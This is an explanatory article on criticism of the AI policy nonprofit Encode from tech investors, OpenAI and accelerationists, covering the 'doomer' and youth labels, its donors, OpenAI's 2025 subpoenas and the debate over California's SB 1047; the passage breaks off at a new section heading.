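# Criticism of Encode from the tech industry and accelerationists, and Encode's replies

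## What is Encode, and do the labels "doomer" and "youth group" fit it?

Encode is a small American nonprofit that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in the summer of 2020, when she was a 15-year-old in San Jose, California. It first focused on the use of algorithms in the criminal courts. Revanur later told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she had come across a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm that courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The algorithm was twice as likely to raise a false alarm about Black defendants as about white ones. California was due to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a similar tool, and Revanur and some 20 or 30 students phoned voters to campaign against it. The measure lost by about 13 points. The students are unlikely to have produced that margin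 by themselves, but Revanur turned the network formed during the campaign into an organisation.

For several years that organisation ran on volunteers. Politico counted 600 high school and college students in the spring of 2023, and TIME counted 800 a few months later. The EFF, a digital rights group that worked with Encode's chapters, put the number at over 1,000 across 40 US states and 30 countries. The students held phone banks, gave workshops on AI ethics and campaigned against facial recognition in schools, according to *Encode Justice*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. Encode has since given up the network. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, not including Revanur, who was still at college. By August 2026 Encode's website showed a staff of ten.

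Encode's reputation, good and bad, comes from its work on a handful of bills. It co-sponsored two in California, where co-sponsors are outside groups that formally back a bill and help negotiate its text. The first, SB 1047, addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The second, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, has similar requirements and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, also requires outside audits. In Washington, Encode backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes deepfake pornography a federal crime, and it has fought preemption, meaning any federal law or order that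 overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

The critics come from several groups. Investors fought SB 1047, among them the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Garry Tan, who heads the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI executives, above all chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, have questioned Encode's motives and its funding. David Sacks attacked the wider AI safety camp while he was President Trump's adviser on AI. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules specific to it, supplied much of the critics' vocabulary. Conservative news outlets joined the criticism in 2026.

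### The doomer label

"Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and want it restrained. Read literally, it fits Encode. It would also fit the more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies who, according to an opinion article in The Guardian, endorsed SB 1047. As an insult, the word also implies that the person expects the catastrophe to happen and really wants AI to stop. Both implications can be checked against the public record.

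Brian Chau, whom Reason's author page lists as executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, made the charge at greatest length. In mid-2024 he warned readers of his newsletter, From the New World, that SB 1047 would hand control to "unelected decels", accelerationist slang for people who want to slow technology down. He wrote that the bill's co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, was an extremist organisation that thinks AI research will probably lead to human extinction. He concluded that the bill was meant to harm AI research itself, when it should have targeted malicious use. That August, after State Senator Scott Wiener had amended the bill, Chau called it "a microcosm of Doomer influence" in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* and attributed the timing of the amendments to a wish to serve the cause's billionaire donors.

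Chau doesn't mention Encode in either post. This weakens his argument, because he infers the bill's purpose from the beliefs of one of its three sponsors. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, describes the third sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely. It contributed a plan for a state computing cluster where academics could train their own models, which would be an unlikely provision in a bill meant to harm AI research.

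Garry Tan replied "EA just doing EA things" to a posted list of organisations that backed SB 1047 and had ties to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement for doing the most good per dollar, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports the exchange but does not say whether Encode was on the list. It introduces Encode separately, as a youth movement, and connects only the Center for AI Safety with EA money. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman that he had not expected a counter-offensive on that scale, since the group tried to stick to "super-reasonable issues". Sacks later attacked a whole network too, calling it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025), and blamed it for the public's dislike of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

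People who attack Encode by name mostly accuse it of something other than doomerism. InfluenceWatch says that it wants "governance and censorship" of algorithms, and dwells on its old blog posts about racism in technology. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) focuses on staff who used to work for Democrats and donors who support the party. Kwon's complaint came after Encode supported some of Elon Musk's arguments against OpenAI in an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case. In posts reprinted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Kwon calls Encode "a safety policy organization", an unusually neutral description from an opponent. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile newsletter article from 2026, comes closest to the doomer charge by placing Encode in a network of people with EA connections, but it accuses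 them of wanting power.

The "doomer" label reached Encode mainly through its allies on SB 1047. The association has some basis, since two of Encode's lawyers, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, came from the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Scott Alexander also includes Encode when he jokes on Astral Codex Ten about "our conspiracy" behind the bill, exempting only one co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action.

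### What Encode believes and what it wants

Revanur did not initially focus on catastrophic risk from AI. In a May 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, she said that in 2020 she thought the main danger was that AI would not be good enough, and that officials would overrate it and defer to biased or unreliable systems (Qureshi 2026). Friends tried and failed to change her mind. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year at college, and using such models every day showed her how badly she had underrated them. She now fears that society underestimates AI. In spring 2023 she gave Politico a slightly different account, saying that the moment came when she read a newspaper article about a seductive and conniving chatbot. The change happened at about the same time in both accounts, and she told Politico then that Encode was "pivoting".

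Encode's concerns go beyond those of an ordinary consumer group. In the *Bulletin* interview, Revanur said that increasingly powerful systems could do existential harm to humanity and that people might lose meaningful control of them. Encode warns on its homepage of bioweapons and of AI that escapes human control entirely. Speaking with Qureshi, Revanur used more of the AI safety world's vocabulary. She said that whoever wins the 2028 presidential election might be in charge during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI capabilities would grow extremely fast, and she described Encode's work as building political power for the cause of AI safety.

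Still, believing that a disaster could happen is different from expecting it. Revanur gives no probability of catastrophe in any of these interviews, and she told the *Bulletin* that people can get this right if they act fast. Chau said the Center for AI Safety thinks extinction is likely, but nothing in Revanur's public account supports saying the same of Encode.

The claim that Encode wants AI stopped is even weaker. In September 2024, Revanur and the actor Jason George wrote in an op-ed urging Newsom to sign SB 1047 that the progress of AI could not and should not be stopped. She had told the *Bulletin* that she chose the name "Encode Justice" to avoid any suggestion of shutting technology down. Encode now calls itself "pro-human pro-AI" on its homepage, and in its press release on SB 53, Revanur presented the bill as a way to keep California the birthplace of major tech innovations.

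Encode's requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its aims than its description of itself, since a group that wanted AI stopped would have reason not to say so on its homepage. The requests are mostly for disclosure: published safety plans, incident reports, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Encode has also asked for a well-resourced federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, military research into making AI reliable, and a rule that only a human can order a nuclear launch. With two other groups, it filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission against Replika, an AI companion app. None of this would halt the development of AI. A wish to shut the technology down is also hard to reconcile with Revanur's statement to Qureshi that she wants Congress and the courts to adopt AI faster, so that the executive branch does not end up as the only part of government that understands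 it.

SB 1047 did go further than disclosure. As Goldman described it in July 2024, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Revanur told Qureshi that Encode likes to start with something a few labs already do voluntarily and turn it into law. It tries not to push too hard too soon, which she thinks may have been part of the trouble with SB 1047. If the risks rise sharply in the next year or two, she said, more aggressive measures may be necessary and Encode will be ready for them, but she did not say what they would be. Opponents are therefore right to see SB 53 as a first step, though nothing she said implies that Encode will eventually seek a ban.

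Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of SB 1047, criticized Encode by name. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he regards the AI safety movement as broadly pro-science and optimistic about technology, which is nearly the opposite of the doomer caricature. But it bothered him that Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause. Some of them, he wrote, dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and simply disliked AI. With enough such allies, the movement could become the anti-AI movement its enemies already say it is.

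Encode has since gone much further in that direction. Revanur's list of partners against preemption ranges from Nashville singers to conservatives who think AI gambles away the human spirit. When Qureshi asked whether such a coalition dilutes Encode's aims, Revanur answered that the group has clear internal lines about what it will support, and that Calvin checks partners' child-safety bills for threats to free speech. Checking the bills is a sensible way to protect speech, but it doesn't address Ball's worry about hostility to the technology. For that, Encode is relying on its own judgment about what to refuse.

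### The youth label

Politico's Ben Schreckinger compared Revanur to Greta Thunberg in May 2023, when she had organised a letter from ten youth groups asking for more young people on AI advisory boards. He wrote that she was the closest thing the new movement had to its own Thunberg, but added that a polite letter was very different from the climate movement's confrontations. He did not mean the comparison as an attack, and Encode reposted the article on its own site. InfluenceWatch and the Washington Examiner have since repeated the comparison in unfriendly profiles, but neither bases an argument on it.

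One could argue, however, that Encode offered youth where expertise was needed. The bluntest statement of this comes from a reader who commented on Astral Codex Ten, groaning at the Thunberg comparison and saying the name "Encode Justice" should have made it obvious that the group was "a bunch of teenagers". The blog's author, who supported Encode, only joked about college applications. Investors and OpenAI executives seem not to have made this argument publicly.

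Revanur had partly invited the "youth group" label when she complained to the Washington Post in 2023 that policymakers cared too much about doctorates and years on Capitol Hill, and too little about "the credential of lived experience". Her complaint was fair for the subjects Encode then worked on. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, told the same newspaper that the students had brought the issues to life, for instance by describing facial recognition cameras in their school hallways. But growing up with a smartphone teaches people little about bioweapons or losing control of an advanced model, and by 2023 Encode was moving towards those subjects. When it was promoting its AI 2030 agenda, a set of demands for world leaders, its director of policy was Adam Billen, a 22-year-old student at American University.

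By 2026, "a bunch of teenagers" no longer described the people writing Encode's positions. Calvin has a Stanford law degree and worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Encode's staff biographies. McGrail clerked for two federal judges and advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Seve Christian spent seven years in California's legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. The staff's expertise is mostly legal and political. Gandhi has a computer science degree and Billen studied data science, but none of the ten biographies mentions machine learning research, so Encode depends on outside scientists for the technical case, such as Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed its platform.

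The other complaint is that a small professional outfit passes itself off as a mass movement. The Dossier's subtitle says that the campaign for an AI bill in Utah was "not a grassroots movement". Revanur more or less agrees. When Qureshi suggested that an angry public ought to favour the old grassroots approach, she replied that it had not worked well enough. She said unpaid high school and college students could flood a congressional office with calls, but turning that into political results was very hard and was not worth the effort. She added that it is almost impossible for her to say "I am the voice of the people" because views on AI are too varied and too often half-formed, and that the claim would not have been true of the old network either.

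Encode's founder now says that those members changed few political outcomes, which is a major concession because almost every profile of Encode cited the headcount for years. People who discounted the "mass movement of a thousand young people" in 2024 were right to do so. But she volunteers the change and gives reasons for it, which answers the suggestion that Encode is hiding it. She says Encode now brings in groups that already have their own views and lets them speak for themselves, such as mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions.

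Encode has not always been that modest in practice. A month before the interview, the Washington Examiner reported that Encode and an allied nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, were running a group in Tennessee under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety. In Utah, Encode had cited favourable poll results in mass texts urging voters to press their representatives. Billen told the newspaper that Encode is nonpartisan and works with policymakers of both parties, which may well be true but is beside the point. Plenty of lobbying groups use the same tactics, and the polls may reflect what people in those states think. But an organisation with its people in Washington and San Francisco that campaigns as "Tennesseans" is presenting its own campaign as the voice of local people, and the critics have a better case on this point than Revanur acknowledged in her answer to Qureshi.

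## Who funds Encode, and was OpenAI entitled to ask?

Critics who doubt that Encode speaks for ordinary people also tend to ask who funds it. David Sacks asked this about the whole AI safety camp. OpenAI asked Encode directly in a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that the recipient may contest.

In November 2025, Sacks claimed on X that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI through a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they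 have given more than $1 billion, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization sees enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing those risks. This doesn't dispute Weiss-Blatt's total, and her point about a few donors looks sound. Sacks's conclusion is much weaker, because Weiss-Blatt's total covers the study of existential risk as well as campaigning about it, and a gap between Chinese and American polls could have many causes. Successful propaganda should also have left the public repeating its message, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed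 out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

Encode does not appear in Roytburg's account of the dispute. OpenAI made a more specific accusation, that Musk or another competitor might be behind Encode and the other small groups that opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, complained that these groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding. She wanted to know whether their backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

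### Encode's donors

Encode's policy, published on its *Donate* page, is to refuse money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. The page lists seven institutional funders. Three have little connection to the AI industry, namely the We Are Family Foundation, America's Promise Alliance and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation. The others are the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list gives no amounts or dates, and it omits Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, which supported Encode early on.

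The figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, are public. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $516,000 for Encode's general support, including $234,000 already awarded as an advance. This was about 1.5% of the round, but it must have been a large sum for such a small organisation. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so Encode does have a backer with a stake in a competitor by O'Leary's test. Encode's policy allows this because it covers executives, not investors. Encode's *Donate* page lists the fund but doesn't mention Tallinn.

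As an investor in Anthropic, Tallinn had a commercial reason to want OpenAI's restructuring blocked, since OpenAI was restructuring partly to raise capital. He had no obvious commercial reason to want SB 53, which also binds Anthropic. Panels of evaluators make most of the funding choices, though Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. All but $12,000 of the funding recommended for Encode came from the fund's three-person Freedom Track panel. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Tallinn asked Encode to do anything about OpenAI.

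However, the grants do fit Weiss-Blatt's description of a small circle. In the same round, Tallinn's evaluators recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, Encode's partner in Tennessee. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three people on the Freedom Track, writes the blog with the fullest record of Encode's dispute with OpenAI. He reprints both sides' posts at length, but he comments as a partisan who had helped to direct money to Encode.

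The connection to Musk is much weaker. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, five years before Encode existed, and the institute has since given Encode an undisclosed sum. It would be a stretch to call that sum Musk's money. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says that Musk doesn't fund Encode and that its staff have never spoken to him.

Encode also says that rank-and-file employees at every frontier AI company have donated to it. Some presumably own shares in OpenAI's competitors, but others must work for OpenAI. Their names are private, as are the sizes of most of the foundation grants, so Jason Kwon was right to say that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Someone with a commercial motive could be giving more than Tallinn does, but there is no public evidence of this.

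### The brief and the subpoenas

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the restructuring until a trial. Encode offered the court an amicus brief supporting his request. The court stamped Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) on 27 December 2024, though Encode's press release is dated 29 December and Revanur has since placed the filing in early 2025. OpenAI had announced the day before the filing that it planned to move control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

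Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that dealt with the restructuring. Its lawyers argued that a charity's directors must put its mission first, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests and, under Delaware law, owe the public no duty. They doubted that such a company could keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell made similar points in Encode's press release (2024). An AI safety group would have had these reasons whether or not Musk was involved. Encode also declared in the brief that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it.

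Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called it "a toss-up" whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, but thought the public interest probably justified an early trial. A month later, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing the company. The counterclaims gave it a legal reason to look for people helping him.

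In August 2025 OpenAI issued one subpoena to Encode and another to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Calvin was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and told him to have a good night.

Kwon later published the nine requests in the subpoena. Most of them dealt with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether he had helped to found Encode, given it money, or coordinated with it on OpenAI, on the lawsuit or on an open letter about the restructuring. Some of these requests also covered Meta, because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Mark Zuckerberg into his bid for OpenAI in February 2025, and request 9 asked about the bid itself. Three of the requests went well beyond Musk:

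- Request 5 demanded documents showing every source of Encode's funding, with the amount and date of each contribution. Compliance would have exposed donors with no connection to Musk, including any OpenAI employees who had given money to a critic of their employer.
- Request 6 demanded all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, or any change to them. OpenAI has its own records on that subject. What it could learn from Encode was what its critics were planning and whom they were talking to.
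- Request 7 demanded all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's potential impact on OpenAI. Coordination with Musk came up only as one thing that the answer should include. The legislature was still debating SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, so Encode's files could have held messages from lawmakers and from OpenAI's own current or former staff.

Encode objected and handed over nothing, telling OpenAI that Musk did not fund it and that it would not share private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimates saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that her staff still worried about their conversations with legislators leaking while the bill was under negotiation.

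At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, Tyler Johnston, and an income of less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston told Field that insurers then refused to cover it, and that at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI suspected another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, partly because its chair lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

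### Kwon's reply

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling his story in a thread on X on 10 October 2025. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon answered the same day, and Zvi reprints his posts and many of the responses.

Kwon began by saying that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file a brief supporting Musk, and that it was strange for a safety organisation to take his side. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, noted that every recipient he knew of had also criticised Musk in public.

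Kwon also called the subpoena a routine step that anyone who enters a lawsuit should expect. Page replied that Encode was never a party to the case, and that although nonprofits file amicus briefs all the time, it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way. Three other recipients, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief in the case but, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon responded that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the plan, in effect treating agreement with Musk as sufficient grounds for suspicion.

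Page thought that OpenAI's counterclaims allowed it to seek information from outsiders about harassment by Musk, provided that its requests were narrow and well-founded. But nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. He added that OpenAI could have found out who funded the brief by reading it. That doesn't fully settle the question, since a backer can pay an organisation's salaries without paying for any particular document. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was harsher, telling Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits, even if it existed, would be relevant to the lawsuit. He called it oppressive to treat small nonprofits like corporate giants, and said that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

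Kwon said that the subpoena was not about SB 53 and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Calvin and others dispute the second claim, but request 7 casts doubt on the first either way. In a second post, Kwon said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. Lawyers often do this, but by Calvin's account OpenAI never answered Encode's objection, so there was no negotiation. OpenAI had also reportedly asked another nonprofit for its documents on SB 1047 and on a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, which makes the wording of request 7 look less accidental.

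Kwon suggested that a group with no relevant information could simply say so. Encode said it had none about Musk, but it could hardly say the same about its funders or a bill it had co-sponsored.

He had a better answer on the deputy's visit. He wrote that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that the vendor had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. That call is hard to reconcile with Calvin's surprise, and nobody has settled the point, though it matters less than what the papers contained.

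Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying it. He accepted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight Musk using information that was already public, and warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The journalist Timothy Lee offered a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have said so and apologised, but he defended the requests.

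Encode's side has made too much of a magistrate judge's criticism of OpenAI. Calvin wrote that the judge, who handles disputes before trial, had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, the stage at which each side collects evidence. In August 2025 the judge did complain about "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August the judge blocked further discovery on Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and on Meta's role in it, at least temporarily, as Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). Those subjects overlap with request 9 and with the questions about Meta, but the judge was not ruling on Encode's subpoena. OpenAI did not press its demands after Encode objected, and discovery then closed.

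OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was funding Encode, and even Zvi didn't fault that request. Requests 6 and 7 are much harder to defend, and request 5 would have exposed all of Encode's donors to find out whether Musk was among them.

A judge had dismissed Musk's case by 21 May 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) appeared. William Savitt, who represented OpenAI at the trial, told The American Lawyer (2026) that the core allegation was that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made false promises to Musk in 2017 and 2018. Encode did not exist then, and OpenAI's victory on that question neither confirms nor refutes its suspicions about Encode's backers. When Kwon defended the subpoena, he cited no payment or message linking Encode to Musk and said only that OpenAI was "still" curious.

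### Encode and OpenAI since the dispute

Revanur ended the public argument with a statement that some people found surprisingly gentle. In a 2026 interview with Revanur, Qureshi read back parts in which she had written that it was reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion, that the company wanted to be a force for good, and that critics singled it out disproportionately. To Qureshi, it looked as if OpenAI had intimidated Revanur and she was now trying to appease it.

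Revanur replied that she had wanted the public to know about the incident, and that the same statement had said OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standards it should hold itself to. But she wanted to be able to deal with OpenAI's lobbyists, whom Encode would meet in every state capital where it worked. She told 80,000 Hours that relations had since improved quite a bit, helped by OpenAI employees who had sympathised with Encode. She felt vindicated when OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315.

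Her tone was consistent with Calvin's original thread, which had also praised OpenAI's safety research and many of its employees. But the concession about collusion hurt Encode somewhat, because it made OpenAI's suspicion sound more reasonable than the evidence warranted and was hard to reconcile with Calvin's charge that the lawsuit was a pretext.

The Illinois bill is weaker support for her approach than she suggests. Good manners may have helped Encode get a hearing, but she attributed OpenAI's change of position partly to pressure from its researchers and partly to the failure of its earlier political strategy, and she declined to credit Encode's relationship with the company. She also continued to criticize OpenAI, calling its political activities "pretty shady" in the same interview.

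## Would the bills Encode backed have stifled innovation?

A group with honest motives and independent donors can still back a bad law. Opponents of SB 1047 sent their complaints to lawmakers and Governor Newsom, not to Encode, but Encode answered some of those complaints as a co-sponsor of the bill.

### What SB 1047 required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's final text, which covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The bill also covered developers who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

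The bill would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft, build the ability to shut it down and publish a safety protocol before training it. Before using or releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not have released the model or used it internally. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

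### Startups and the jail claim

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener, the bill's author, that compliance would burden startups most because they lack big companies' "armies of lawyers". The firm, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, said that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, citing several of its startups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold applied to spending on computing for one model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on a single training run.

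The firm also said that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) treats this as a misreading of who counted as a developer. The firm was partly right, because the draft clause it quoted set a limit in computing operations but not in dollars, whereas the final text sets both.

Its better argument was that a model that was exceptional in 2024 would soon be ordinary, because the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. The $100 million condition largely answers this, since small developers would have stayed below it as computing got cheaper, and a company that can spend that much on one model can afford lawyers. Some startups might still have suffered indirectly if a court had ordered a developer to withdraw a model their products relied on. In *Setting the Record Straight*,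 an open letter to House Democrats, Encode's Gandhi called the estimated cost of compliance relatively low, but neither he nor Andreessen Horowitz gave a figure.

In a letter signed by roughly 140 startups, Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The draft did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out. But perjury means knowingly lying, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. Brookings agreed with Wiener and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury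 and even more rarely win convictions.

Andreessen Horowitz put the objection more carefully. It accepted that perjury requires knowledge, but said executives would have to swear to guesses about the size and likelihood of disasters, and would list every conceivable risk to protect themselves. That was a reasonable criticism of the clause, and in August 2024 legislators replaced the threat of perjury with ordinary civil liability. Chau conceded in From the New World that this was an improvement, but said the bill would still fine researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". The main fines could be large, up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but individuals and small companies don't train $100 million models.

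### Open models

Critics had a stronger case on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the shutdown requirement applied even to models that had left the developer's control. Wiener had already denied this, saying that an amendment made the point "crystal clear". The amendment was less clear than he said. Brookings found the wording ambiguous, and legislators later specified that the requirement applied only to models the developer controlled.

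The bill also raised a question of liability, because developers would have had to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models as well as the originals. Gandhi replied that if someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, the responsibility passed to them. But according to Brookings, a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The original developer would have remained responsible for copies altered that cheaply, and a jury might have decided that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model openly was careless in itself. Ordinary negligence law might already have led to the same result, so it is hard to say how much the bill would have added.

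Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two House Democrats from California, feared that developers would respond by keeping their most capable models closed, which seems plausible. Supporters could have answered that the bill's purpose was to discourage the open release of any model that can help build a bioweapon. Gandhi instead overstated his case by calling it inaccurate to say that the bill would slow open-source innovation. He also pointed to CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, but the bill left its funding to a later budget.

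### California's industry

Google said that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Y Combinator argued that companies would have a reason to leave California because those elsewhere would escape the rules. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the draft never mentioned doing business in the state. The final definition of a developer doesn't either, so a court might have had to decide how widely the law applied.

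Gandhi thought that no sensible company would give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid a modest rule. Wiener added that people had also predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law, and that it never came. The best opposing evidence came from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had announced they would hold back AI products there because of EU regulation. Companies do sometimes withhold products from a large market, but that is a less drastic step than moving their laboratories.

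### Speculative risks

Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren and Eshoo, wrote to Newsom on 15 August 2024 that methods for understanding AI's risks were "still in their infancy". Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Four days later, after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo said the bill neglected real harms such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

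The charge of neglecting present harms was weak. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) had already listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems, and Gandhi said Encode worked on present harms as well as future ones. Wiener also denied that the bill was about "Terminator" scenarios. He said it dealt with engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, which national security experts took seriously.

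The complaint about testing was harder to answer. Gandhi said that NIST, the federal standards agency, had released guidance in July, but Wiener acknowledged that the guidance was not yet final. The bill only required developers to consider such guidance. Even so, "reasonable care" is an awkward standard when experts disagree about what careful testing looks like. Gandhi replied that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that the top laboratories had already promised the White House they would run similar tests. Those promises show that the companies thought they could do some testing, but not that anyone knew how much was enough.

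### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for "the most basic functions". He also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Newsom partly agreed with the House Democrats about the evidence, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that California might well need to act alone. He didn't mention open models, jail or companies leaving the state. Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, which feared that the bill would cover small developers, he worried that it would leave them out.

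### What changed in SB 53

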